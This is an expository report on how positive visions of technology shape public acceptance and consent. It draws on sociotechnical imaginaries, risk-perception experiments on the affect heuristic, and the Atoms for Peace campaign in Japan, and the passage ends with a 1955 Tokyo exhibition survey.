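# Positive visions of the future and public consent to transformative technologies

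## Visions, acceptance and consent: what the terms mean

Positive visions of the future are public descriptions of a better society that some technology would make possible. Governments, companies and scientists have offered them for nuclear power, genetically modified crops and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Many of the people who would bear the risks of these technologies have no part in building them. Their agreement matters for moral reasons and for practical ones, since public opposition can stop a power station.

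Whether such visions changed what people accepted is a separate question from whether they hid the risks. A campaign might win over a public that knows the dangers. It's also possible for a promoter to keep quiet about a danger without changing anyone's mind, because newspapers had already reported it or because nobody was listening to the promoter.

### Visions, forecasts, advertisements and hype

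In this report, a vision is a public description of a desirable future that its promoters say a technology will make attainable. A vision recommends the future it describes, whereas a forecast only claims that something will happen or how likely it is. Someone who estimates a 5% chance of a serious reactor accident over twenty years is not recommending anything, and others can check the forecaster's record later. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal for a research project due to start in 2007, that the collective visions they meant to study both describe futures people could attain and prescribe futures they ought to attain. In practice, forecasts and visions overlap. For example, a planning office's growth figure becomes part of a vision when a minister cites it publicly as a reason to build. *Navigating foresight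 in a sea of expectations* (2012) describes technical fields as saturated with anticipation, some of it formal, such as exercises in which planners set out possible futures, and much of it informal.

An advertiser wants a customer to buy something, and the customer can decline. The promoter of a vision usually wants things that individuals cannot so easily withhold on their own, such as tax money, a licence or a piece of land near a town. An advertisement can still present a vision, as when an electricity company sells power with a picture of the effortless household of 1980.

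*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) treats hype as overpromising that exaggerates a technology's benefits and plays down its limits. Many visions are not hype. A health official who described a world without smallpox in 1967 was offering a vision, and by 1980 the world was free of the disease. Belsunces Gonçalves also coins the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. The paper is about AI, but the definition fits any promise without a date. Vague promises also tend to last longer. When a narrowly defined product such as insulin disappoints, its makers find it hard to recover, but the backers of a technology with no fixed use can announce a new one.

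### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Most visions never get beyond speeches, but a few become part of how a country understands itself. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for these few. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim work in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other, and they developed the idea by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They originally defined imaginaries as national, in wording quoted by Nerlich (2015), describing them as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that appear in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects.

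The 2007 proposal illustrates the idea with a scandal in South Korea. In 2005, the celebrated biologist Hwang Woo-Suk was exposed for fabricating results on human stem cells and breaking ethical rules. In a poll afterward, nearly 70% of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce early embryos by cloning. Foreign observers attributed this to nationalism. Jasanoff and colleagues argued that people had interpreted the scandal through a picture of the country's future in which home-grown technology had to be protected from foreign competitors, rather than ignoring the ethics.

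In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015), a collection of case studies from several continents, Jasanoff dropped the nation from the definition of imaginaries and redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". People who hold an imaginary share an understanding of the social order that science and technology can produce and that would support further science. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne point out that the change allowed it to cover the visions of companies, social movements and professional bodies. The new definition also set three conditions, which are best considered separately because a vision can meet one but not another.

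According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. It is less clear how many people must share it. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* examines Buan, a rural Korean town that was in a dispute over a nuclear waste repository from 2003 to 2005. Residents shared a vision of a good society and expressed it publicly, but it never spread to the rest of the nation. Their vision seems not to qualify as an imaginary under the 2009 definition, but it might under the later one if a town counts as a large enough group.

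Institutions also have to take up a vision, by writing it into laws, budgets, agencies and school curricula, so that it outlasts the enthusiasm of its first promoters. This can happen without wide agreement, so the existence of a policy does not show that the public supports it. Hendriks and colleagues cite work on "negative emissions" in Sweden, meaning technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the vision, but the wider society did not respond.

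Finally, people perform the vision in public, in speeches, exhibitions, demonstrations and ceremonies. One example is President Eisenhower's 1953 speech at the United Nations, which launched the Atoms for Peace campaign for civilian nuclear technology. The speaker's position matters a good deal. Barkett (2026) observes in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that a claim about humanity's future can be drawn into a collective vision when it comes from the head of the firm building the technology, but carries no such weight when it comes from an anonymous blogger.

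The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* also contrasts imaginaries with policy agendas, which are more explicit, more goal-directed and more politically accountable. This complicates consent, because it is much less obvious how citizens would vote against a picture of the future than against a bill when no one has put that picture to them as a proposal.

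In *Capturing the invisible*, a critical survey of how energy research uses the concept of imaginaries, Rudek (2021) complains that Jasanoff and Kim do not explain how a particular imaginary comes to be collectively held, or how anyone could measure its effects. How an imaginary comes to be collectively held is nearly the same question as whether visions change what people accept. Calling a vision an imaginary indicates that it spread, but doesn't explain why.

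### How promises attract money and allies

The sociology of expectations studies what promises do while a technology is still unfinished. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as looking at the future instead of into it. Researchers ask who is using a prediction and for what purpose, rather than whether it is right. Mads Borup and colleagues, in a 2006 article that Hendriks and colleagues quote, define expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". These are narrower than imaginaries and more plainly strategic. Researchers announce that a field is promising, a funder pays for some work, and rival laboratories see the money and decide they must join. Their arrival then looks like proof that the field was promising. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, followed this process in a research project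 at the chemical company Akzo, in the rise of membrane filters and in the international race for high-definition television. He concluded that promises turn into requirements, so that engineers must deliver what was first presented as a possibility. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reports a similar finding about national AI strategies, where a "lock-in" sets in because investments must produce returns and promises must be fulfilled.

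A promise that attracts money and workers can still fail. Brown and Michael, who studied transplanting animal organs into people, call the past "littered with failed futures". Winning over investors and rival engineers also doesn't show that the public was persuaded, since the public has different things to lose. But if a promise has already drawn in billions and a workforce by the time anyone consults the voters, saying no puts far more money and jobs at risk than it would have at the start.

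### Acceptance and consent

Acceptance means that people tolerate, use or support a technology, whatever their reasons and however much they know about it. Pollsters measure it with surveys, and companies measure it by sales. Sometimes the only sign is a lack of protest. Acceptance includes enthusiasts, people who have never thought about the technology, and a family that dislikes a nearby plant but can't afford to move.

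Consent requires more than acceptance. People consent to a proposal when they agree to it knowing what it is, understanding its risks and being free to refuse. They don't have to be enthusiastic, so a patient may consent to an operation she dreads. A consumer can accept a food ingredient without consenting to it if she has never heard of it.

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what consent involves, and it grew out of abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential to research on human beings and gave subjects the freedom to end their participation. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, named information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent. A doctor must therefore tell a patient what the procedure is, what might go wrong and what the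 alternatives are. The patient must understand this, so her signature on a form in a language she can't read is not consent. She must decide without coercion or manipulation. She must also be able to refuse, which means the surgeon must not operate if she says no. Although writers often include this last condition in voluntariness, it should be a separate condition for technologies, because a person can be free of all pressure and still find that her refusal has no effect.

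Individual consent is hard to apply to a reactor because an accident could harm everyone nearby, whereas an operation is done to one patient. If every resident must agree, one can veto the plant for everybody, including neighbours who would rather accept the risk than keep breathing coal smoke. If a majority is enough, the minority must live with a danger it refused, which no doctor may impose on a patient. Some of those affected can't take part at all because they haven't been born. Radioactive waste takes 10,000 years or more to become harmless, according to a French news item that Jasanoff showed to a nuclear workshop in Paris (*Between Dread and Denial*, 2019).

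Disclosure is also harder with a new technology, because its worst risks may be unknown to everyone, including its promoters. When people can't see or smell a hazard, they depend on the institutions that measure it. Jasanoff cites the sociologist Ulrich Beck's claim that citizens in the nuclear age have lost sovereignty over their own senses.

Tacit consent is the old idea that people agree to a society's arrangements by staying in it and enjoying its benefits. David Hume objected in 1748 with the example of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man does not agree to the captain's authority by staying on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Likewise, someone who keeps using the electricity grid does not consent to it by doing so.

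Societies have found partial substitutes for the patient's refusal. Jasanoff lists informed consent among several rights that citizens have gained under US law, alongside rights to know about exposure to risks, to demand reasons, to take part in decisions and offer expertise, and to challenge irrational decisions and appeal. One might read the other rights as attempts to give a group some of what consent gives an individual, but they don't provide all of it. Collective consent is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, depending on how much people knew and whether a refusal would have counted.

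A vision can weaken consent in several ways. A promoter who describes only benefits has failed at disclosure. One who convinces people that the technology is inevitable may lead them to stop using their power to refuse, even though they still have it. A vision may also mask a risk, meaning that it leads people to know less about the risk, or give it less weight, than they otherwise would. Masking depends on the effect on the audience rather than the promoter's intent, so even a sincere enthusiast can mask a risk. A vision can also change people's minds without masking anything. For example, a town may learn that a plant will bring 500 jobs and decide that an unchanged danger is now worth running, because it is weighing the same risk against a larger benefit.

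### What would count as evidence

Acceptance can change for reasons other than a campaign. Suppose 40% of a country's adults favour a technology before a campaign and 55% favour it a year later. The campaign may have caused all of the 15-point rise or none of it, because something else, such as a doubling of fuel prices, may have raised support. Researchers therefore need to compare this with a similar group or country that the campaign did not reach. If support there rose from 40% to 50% over the same year, the estimated effect is (55 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 5 points, assuming support would otherwise have changed equally in both. An experiment gives better evidence of cause because researchers choose at random which respondents read about the benefits, so other differences between the groups should even out. But reading a paragraph on a screen is a poor substitute for a ten-year campaign.

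The Hwang poll meets neither standard. It was a single survey, taken in one country after the event. The appeal of a national vision and personal loyalty to a famous scientist would explain the result about equally well.

Much of the literature on imaginaries has the same limitation, as its practitioners acknowledge. *Methodological Pointers*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, says that interpretive comparison between countries does not necessarily aim to find causal connections that hold across cases, and warns that official texts favour the imaginations of elites. Barkett, who analyses essays by the heads of two AI companies, says close reading can't establish whether audiences were persuaded. Historical studies would help, since only older visions have had time to come true or fail, but Hendriks and colleagues found fewer than ten among their 306 articles. This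 work is good evidence of what promoters promised and how the promises entered policy, but most of the evidence on whether those promises changed minds has to come from polls and experiments.

To show that promoters hid a risk, a researcher must first show that they knew of it, since a risk nobody had discovered could not be hidden, and then that they left it out of what they told the public. The evidence of what they knew should be memos, minutes or test results from the time, because people commonly redefine their earlier expectations to fit the way things turned out, as Brown and Michael note. Such documents can help show that promoters omitted the risk, but to establish masking, the researcher must also find out what the audience believed and whether it could have learned of the danger elsewhere.

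The useful records on consent are often routine documents, such as the leaflet sent to each household, the wording on the ballot paper, and the clause that set out what the government would do if voters said no.

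## How hearing about benefits changes the sense of risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used American accident statistics to estimate how much danger a society will accept in return for a benefit. He reasoned that if millions of people kept driving and flying, they must be willing to tolerate the death rates. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his two best-known results. The acceptability of a risk appeared to be "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits (real or imagined)". People also seemed willing to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those that others imposed on them.

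As a formula, the first result is:

R = kB³

Here R is the risk of death that people accept, B is the yearly benefit to each person in dollars, and k is a constant, which is roughly a thousand times larger for voluntary activities than for involuntary ones. For example, the residents of a town might each get $200 a year from a nearby power station and accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance that it will kill them. If the benefit doubled to $400, they would accept 2³ = 8 times the risk, or eight in a million. For a hobby worth the same $200 a year, they would accept about one in a thousand. They would accept that risk from the power station too if its benefit rose tenfold, to $2,000 a year, because 10³ = 1,000.

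The words "real or imagined" matter for visions of the future because they extend Starr's rule to benefits that people only believe in. If Starr was right, a promoter who persuades the town that its $200 benefit is worth $400 makes the town willing to accept eight times the risk, even though the station is no safer or more useful than before.

Starr's exponent does not hold up well. He took it partly from the pay of miners, whose accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that a miner in a safe pit would still earn something. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour as basic pay, risk rose roughly linearly with the remaining wage. They also fitted new curves to Starr's figures for other activities. The exponent was 1.8 for voluntary risks, so doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5, and about 6 for involuntary risks, where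 doubling the benefit would multiply it by about 64. The involuntary curve had only three usable points, because Starr had no benefit figure for the fourth, natural disasters, and placed it arbitrarily.

Benefits were also hard to price. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it, but Otway and Cohen showed that using the utilities' own output gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand.

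A better exponent would not answer the more basic objection that past behaviour does not show informed acceptance. Otway and Cohen pointed out that people had made these choices with imperfect information, and that the statistics record how many died rather than how dangerous people thought the activity was. A miner who has never seen the accident figures and lives in a valley with no other employer counts in such data as accepting the risk. Starr had therefore measured acceptance rather than consent, and the data are ambiguous even about acceptance. Car travel grew about sevenfold as driving became safer, but disposable income grew about fourfold over the same period, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

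The biologist Joshua Lederberg criticised Starr's paper in a newspaper column. Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, told him in a 1970 letter that the analysis was approximate and exploratory, and that he had not meant it as an argument for nuclear power.

### Why useful things seem safer

Starr's relation describes a trade, as when a town accepts an unchanged danger in return for 500 jobs. Masking would occur only if talk of benefits made the danger itself seem smaller.

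In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about risks and benefits instead of inferring their views from accident records. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the benefits and risks of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk from each would be acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high. They would accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial, which agrees in direction with Starr's result, but they did not think the more beneficial things were actually riskier.

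*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) cites this survey and two later ones as evidence that people see less risk in things they think are more beneficial. That overstates the 1978 result, since Fischhoff's group reported little systematic relationship between perceived benefit and perceived existing risk. The inverse link is much clearer in later work. People tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk.

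This is odd because, as Finucane and colleagues argue, risk and benefit probably rise together in the world. A very useful technology may be dangerous or safe, but a useless and dangerous one is unlikely to survive, because someone will ban it. So among the technologies still in use, the more useful ones should, if anything, be riskier.

Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit was robust and depended on a person's overall evaluation of the technology. They had people rate activities on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful. Those who liked an activity tended to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the opposite. This suggested the affect heuristic, the proposed habit of judging both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling. Slovic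 (2000), in *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, defines affect as a sense of goodness or badness that arises quickly and automatically, such as people's reactions to the words "treasure" and "hate". It is weaker than fear or joy.

This kind of correlation can't show that praising a technology makes it seem safer, because people who already believe nuclear power is safe may become more willing to notice its uses. Finucane and colleagues therefore ran two experiments.

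### Two experiments with students

The first experiment tested whether the link grows stronger when people have little time to think. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants, for their risk and benefit to Australian society on seven-point scales. About half could take as long as they liked. The others watched a clock on the screen run from green to red in 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

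The researchers then calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings for each item. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who saw more benefit always saw proportionally less risk, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For nuclear power plants, it was −0.30 with time pressure and −0.07 without. Thirteen of the 23 items had a statistically significant negative correlation under time pressure, compared with only two without it.

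This fits the affect heuristic, since consulting a feeling takes less time than weighing pros and cons. But with 28 students in one group and 26 in the other, the figures for single items are unreliable. A second analysis, of how each student's ratings varied across items, found a smaller difference (−0.45 against −0.33) that was only marginally significant. When the students could take their time, the link between perceived risk and benefit was weak for most items, so people who study a proposal at length may be less prone to it than people who glance at a headline.

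The second experiment is closer to what a promoter does. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Students were randomly assigned to read that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high or that the risks were low. Each text covered only benefits or only risks. The text praising nuclear power described an almost unlimited source of electricity that would free the country from imported oil and contribute to its prosperity, and did not mention safety. The warning text covered Chernobyl, unpredictable failures, and waste that would need guarding for thousands of years.

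People don't seem to judge risk and benefit separately, since in most cases reading about one also changed their rating of the other. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

Many students did not follow the average pattern. Each student read three texts, which gave 657 attempts at persuasion. The text moved its target rating in the intended direction in half of these attempts, left it unchanged in a third, and moved it in the opposite direction in the remaining 16%. Even when the text moved its target rating as intended, the other rating moved as predicted only 45% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as the theory predicts in about 23% of all attempts.

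### The replication and its asymmetry

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with far more people, using the original texts, technologies and ten-point scales. The final analysis included 1,552 adults, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They published their plans in advance and excluded participants who guessed the hypothesis. Unlike the original analysis, their statistical model accounted for each person giving several answers.

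The table shows how much people changed the rating that their text did not address, averaged over the three technologies.

| What people read | Rating the text did not address | Predicted change | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Perceived risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Perceived risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Perceived benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
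| Risks are low | Perceived benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. Praise of benefits lowered perceived risk, warnings lowered perceived benefit, and reassurance about safety raised perceived benefit. The exception was the text that described the benefits as small. It made people see the technologies as less beneficial but did not raise perceived risk, which if anything fell slightly. In the original experiment, the same exception appeared for nuclear power and food preservatives, so it is probably not an accident of one sample.

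Praise had a modest effect. If the Oregon students who began at 7.48 had lowered their risk rating for nuclear power by 0.62, they would have ended at 6.86, still well above the level that the replication labelled "moderate risk". Even 0.62 may be an overestimate, because people's ratings may drift a little when they answer the same question again, and the experiment had no group that rated everything twice without reading anything. Comparing the two groups who read about benefits gives a safer figure, since they were assigned at random. Those who read praise lowered their risk rating by 0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48 points more than those who read that the benefits were small. The corresponding difference for the texts about risk was 1.01 + 0.74 = 1.75 points.

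Efendic and colleagues suggest two reasons for the asymmetry. Information about small benefits may not stir any feeling. One such text was about how natural gas can't run a refrigerator or light a room, which is unlikely to alarm readers. Alternatively, people may know that technologies with few benefits are rarely allowed to be very dangerous, which may cancel out any bad feeling the text produces.

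### What a promoter gains by praising benefits

A company that wants to build a reactor has to decide what to tell the neighbours. If it praises the benefits, it can expect the neighbours to see a little less risk. If it does not mention the benefits, it gives up that reduction, but these results do not suggest that the reactor will seem more dangerous. Even neighbours who conclude that the electricity is not worth much would probably not raise their estimate of the danger. However, the experiment tested a text about small benefits, not silence.

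Praising a technology's benefits can therefore lower the risk people perceive, while staying silent about them doesn't raise it. But the company could still lose support by staying silent, even if perceived risk doesn't change, because people who see little benefit have less reason to accept the danger, however large they think it is. Fischhoff's respondents were willing to accept less risk from things they found less useful.

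If the company's opponents argue that nobody needs the electricity, they may weaken the case for the reactor, but they probably won't make it look more dangerous. Warning about accidents is likely to raise perceived risk and also make the benefits look smaller. Reassurance from the company about safety is likely to have the opposite effects.

When a promoter reassures people by citing the accident rate, a journalist or regulator can check the claim. Praise of cheap and plentiful electricity also lowers perceived risk, but it makes no claim about danger to check. A promoter could therefore mask a risk using only true statements and without concealing any documents. This practice is hard to police by looking for false statements about safety.

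### Whether feeling is the cause

The evidence from the two student experiments is weaker than Slovic, Peters and colleagues claim in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (2005), where they write that the experiments "demonstrate that affect influences judgment directly". Finucane and Slovic said in the original paper that neither experiment ruled out more deliberate reasoning. Neither experiment measured what people felt between reading a text and giving a rating. Efendic and colleagues did not measure this either, and they say their results do not show that feeling is the cause.

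The main rival explanation is that people report a net judgment of harms and benefits. Suppose a woman thinks a reactor has a small chance of a serious accident, then learns that it will supply half her region's electricity. When asked again how risky it is, she gives a lower number because she takes the question to mean how bad the reactor is overall, even though her estimate of the chance of an accident hasn't changed. Efendic and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

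Whether praise masks risk depends largely on which explanation is right. If the affect heuristic is right, the woman now believes the reactor is less dangerous than she did before, though she learned nothing about its safety that would justify the change. If she is reporting a net judgment, she has only made the kind of trade that Starr described. A ten-point scale can't distinguish the two. Researchers could do better with a more concrete question, such as how many serious accidents people expect in the next twenty years.

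The asymmetry doesn't settle which explanation is right. People who report a net judgment should rate the risk higher after learning that the benefits are small, and so should people who rely on an overall feeling, but risk ratings did not rise. Either explanation therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that small benefits attract little attention.

People may also have reasonably inferred lower risk from what they read about benefits. The text praising nuclear power mentioned that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity. A reader could conclude that such a widely used technology had probably passed many inspections and had not killed large numbers of people. The lower risk rating might even be more accurate than the earlier one. Finucane and colleagues tried to write texts with no logical bearing on the other rating, but it's hard to describe a technology's success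 without implying something about its safety record.

Some indirect evidence suggests that feeling plays a role. Efendic and colleagues found a somewhat stronger inverse link between perceived risk and benefit among American participants who reported a more pleasant mood. They also cite an experiment in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised perceived risk, but they cite later work by Efendic in which how easily examples came to mind affected risk judgments more than feeling did. It seems fairly well established that information about only the risks or only the benefits of these technologies also changes how people rate the other, but it is much less certain that feeling causes this.

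### Beyond the first few minutes

In both the original experiment and the replication, people gave their second ratings straight after reading texts that contained no opposing argument. In a public debate, people hear opposing arguments and often decide much later. A half-point effect that disappeared overnight would hardly matter to a town that votes a year later. The closest thing to a debate in the replication was a group of 192 British participants who read about both risks and benefits, but Efendic and colleagues left them out of the analysis because the combination made it impossible to test the inverse link.

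Adding the separate averages together can't fill the gap, because people may interpret a second message in light of the first. Efendic and colleagues describe research in which people evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power because they already had worse feelings about it. By the same logic, praise might do little to improve people's opinion of a technology they already dread. It might do more for one they have never heard of, though its effect would also depend heavily on whether they trusted the person praising it.

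In an experiment Slovic describes, participants saw a smiling or frowning face for 1/250 of a second, too briefly to notice it, and then an ideograph, a written character, for two seconds. They preferred the characters that followed a smile. The researchers reversed the faces in a later session, but the first impressions persisted. Slovic also cites a review of more than 200 experiments in which repeated exposure alone made people like things more. A campaign that reaches the public first and repeats its message for years might benefit from both tendencies. But people who must decide whether to live beside a reactor have good reason to reconsider their first impression, unlike participants judging unfamiliar characters, who had nothing at stake.

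Campaigns also promise more than these short texts did. Slovic and colleagues report that when an outcome is emotionally powerful, people pay too little attention to how likely it is. The thought of winning a lottery feels much the same at odds of one in 10,000 as at one in 10 million. If people respond to a promised age of limitless energy in the same way, they may weigh it almost as if it were certain, even when they doubt it will arrive. Researchers can't test this with a text that describes the present output of existing power stations.

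## Atoms for Peace: the campaign and its effect on opinion

In the experiments on nuclear power, people read a few sentences of praise and rated the risks minutes later. Atoms for Peace promoted the same technology for years, through films, radio, newspapers, exhibitions and a working reactor that visitors could look into. The campaign was closer than a laboratory study to how a whole public forms its view, but it had no randomly chosen control group. Japan is the most useful country to examine because its people had more reason than anyone else to fear nuclear technology, American officials polled opinion there during the campaign, and many of their records are now public.

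### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

The campaign grew out of a plan to make Americans more aware of nuclear danger. In January 1953, a panel of government consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer warned that the Soviet Union would one day have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many the United States had. The panel thought the present danger was "not of hysteria but of complacency" (quoted in Chernus, *Candor And Korea*), and it wanted the government to speak candidly about nuclear weapons.

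The National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, also agreed, because it worried that voters who felt safe might refuse to pay for a long Cold War and that terrified voters might demand too much military spending or lose heart. Eisenhower's adviser C. D. Jackson was to find a middle way with a publicity programme called Operation Candor. The July 1953 version, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat*, had six fifteen-minute broadcasts by the president and senior officials and an advertising campaign to accompany them.

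Eisenhower found the speeches that Jackson drafted for him "gloomy", said he didn't want to "scare the country to death", and asked for a message of hope, according to the blogger johnw in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*. In August he came up with one himself, an international pool of atomic material for peaceful use, according to a later letter by Jackson that the Eisenhower Foundation describes.

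Eisenhower began his speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953 by describing American atomic weapons (Eisenhower Library, *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1953). He said the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He then proposed an international agency that would collect uranium and other material from national stockpiles and allocate it to medicine, farming and electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

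He also told the delegates that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and already existed. This was true in a narrow sense, because American engineers had first generated electricity from a reactor two years earlier. He then asked who could doubt that scientists with enough material would rapidly make it universal and economic. There was some reason for doubt, since nobody had yet run a commercial nuclear power station.

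Eisenhower told the delegates that one purpose of Atoms for Peace was to help people and governments start losing their "fear of the atom". Some officials hoped that this change in feeling would extend to weapons. Kuznick (2011) quotes Stefan Possony, a consultant to the government's Psychological Strategy Board, who argued that people would accept the atomic bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy was also serving constructive ends. Decades before psychologists proposed the affect heuristic, Possony was assuming that a good feeling about one use of the atom would spread to another.

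The idea of the peaceful atom predates Eisenhower's 1953 speech. *A Thousand Years into One*, a chapter of Hamblin's book *The Wretched Atom*, traces it to the Truman administration, which promoted radioactive isotopes for research and medicine. Soon after Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, Democrats called for a "global atomic Marshall Plan", named after the American programme of aid to postwar Europe. People in many countries had therefore heard about the peaceful atom before Eisenhower spoke, which makes it harder to say when any effect of his campaign on their opinions began.

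### Films, radio and a glowing reactor

By February 1954, the Operations Coordinating Board, which carried out the National Security Council's decisions, had a working plan for publicising the speech. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace* lists the plan's intended channels, which included radio, television, film, schools, trade unions, churches, businesses and farm leaders. The board also wanted practical results to publicise, such as a scientific school for foreigners and a larger supply of isotopes, because it thought promises alone would not keep foreign confidence for long.

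The US Information Agency (USIA), the government's publicity service abroad, carried out much of the campaign. Japan Press Weekly cites a USIA report that the United States gave Japanese radio stations 18,000 hours of programmes on atomic subjects between October 1954 and September 1955. That is about 49 hours a day, so the agency presumably counted the same recordings many times as they went to different stations. The figure measures what the Americans supplied, and the audience may have been much less impressive.

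In August 1955, the United Nations held a scientific conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, records that 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and 1,428 participants came. American officials wanted the conference to look scientific, and according to *Geneva Conference*, an official American account, the organisers made every effort to "subdue politics". Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, places the conference within an American effort to win "hearts and minds" and argues that the scientists' appeal to internationalism served national ends.

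The public could visit an exhibition next to the conference. Time's *The Philosophers' Stone* describes its main attraction, an American research reactor at the bottom of a pool 21 feet deep. Visitors leaned over the clear water and saw the uranium plates glowing blue. About 36,200 people saw the American exhibits in two weeks. Few of them could have judged a paper on reactor physics, but all of them could see that they were standing safely above a running reactor. Because the reactor was small and supervised by experts, however, visitors could learn very little from it about the safety of a large power station.

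### The Lucky Dragon and the newspaper owner

On 1 March 1954, less than three months after the speech, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was 85 miles away and outside the official danger zone. Some of the contaminated tuna went on sale in Japanese cities before anyone realised, and people ate it. One of the crew, Kuboyama Aikichi, died in September. Housewives in a Tokyo district had begun a petition against hydrogen bombs in May, and by the following year about 32 million people, a third of Japan's population, had signed such petitions.

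American officials saw this as a problem that the peaceful atom could help solve. *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) found that within a week of the news an adviser named Erskine was urging a "vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy", including a reactor for Japan. By the end of April, officials had proposed exhibitions and closer contacts with sympathetic Japanese scientists, politicians and journalists.

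The most useful of these contacts was Matsutaro Shoriki, who owned the *Yomiuri* newspaper and the Nippon Television network. The occupation authorities had imprisoned him for two years as a suspected war criminal, then released him without trial. He was fiercely anti-communist and had already worked with American companies to bring television to Japan. His lieutenant, Shibata Hidetoshi, wrote in his memoirs that he had explained the strategy to an American, Daniel Watson, by quoting a Japanese saying about controlling poison with poison. They would use the good side of nuclear power to "smash anti-nuclear sentiment". The historian Yamazaki Masakatsu doubts that the conversation was so dramatic, but he has confirmed from American documents that Watson worked in Japan and had a role in the campaign.

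In May 1955, Shoriki's *Yomiuri* promoted a tour by John Jay Hopkins, head of the American defence company General Dynamics. Hopkins had been making speeches about a Marshall Plan for atomic energy in which his own company would take part, and Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* reports that the invitation surprised him. The CIA had helped arrange the visit. Shoriki had entered parliament in February 1955 and became minister for atomic energy around the end of the year, so by the time his newspaper sponsored the American exhibition in Tokyo, he was campaigning for a policy he expected to run.

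### What visitors to the Tokyo exhibition told the pollsters

The exhibition opened on 1 November 1955 with a Shinto purification ceremony and a message from Eisenhower. It covered electricity, cancer treatment, food preservation and insect control, but not weapons. Guided tours lasted at least an hour and a half, and visitors could operate "magic hands", the mechanical arms technicians use to handle radioactive material.

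Four days after the exhibition closed, the Tokyo office of the United States Information Agency (1955) sent Washington a telegram with the results of an opinion survey conducted at the site. The table gives the four questions reported in the telegram. The first "before" figure is approximate because the surviving copy is smudged.

| Share of respondents who | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
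| Expected to benefit personally from atomic energy in their lifetime | about 76% | 87% | +11 |
| Wanted Japan to go ahead with atomic research on a broad scale | 76% | 85% | +9 |
| Thought the US had made the greatest progress in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% | +14 |
| Believed the US sincerely wanted to share its atomic know-how | 41% | 53% | +12 |

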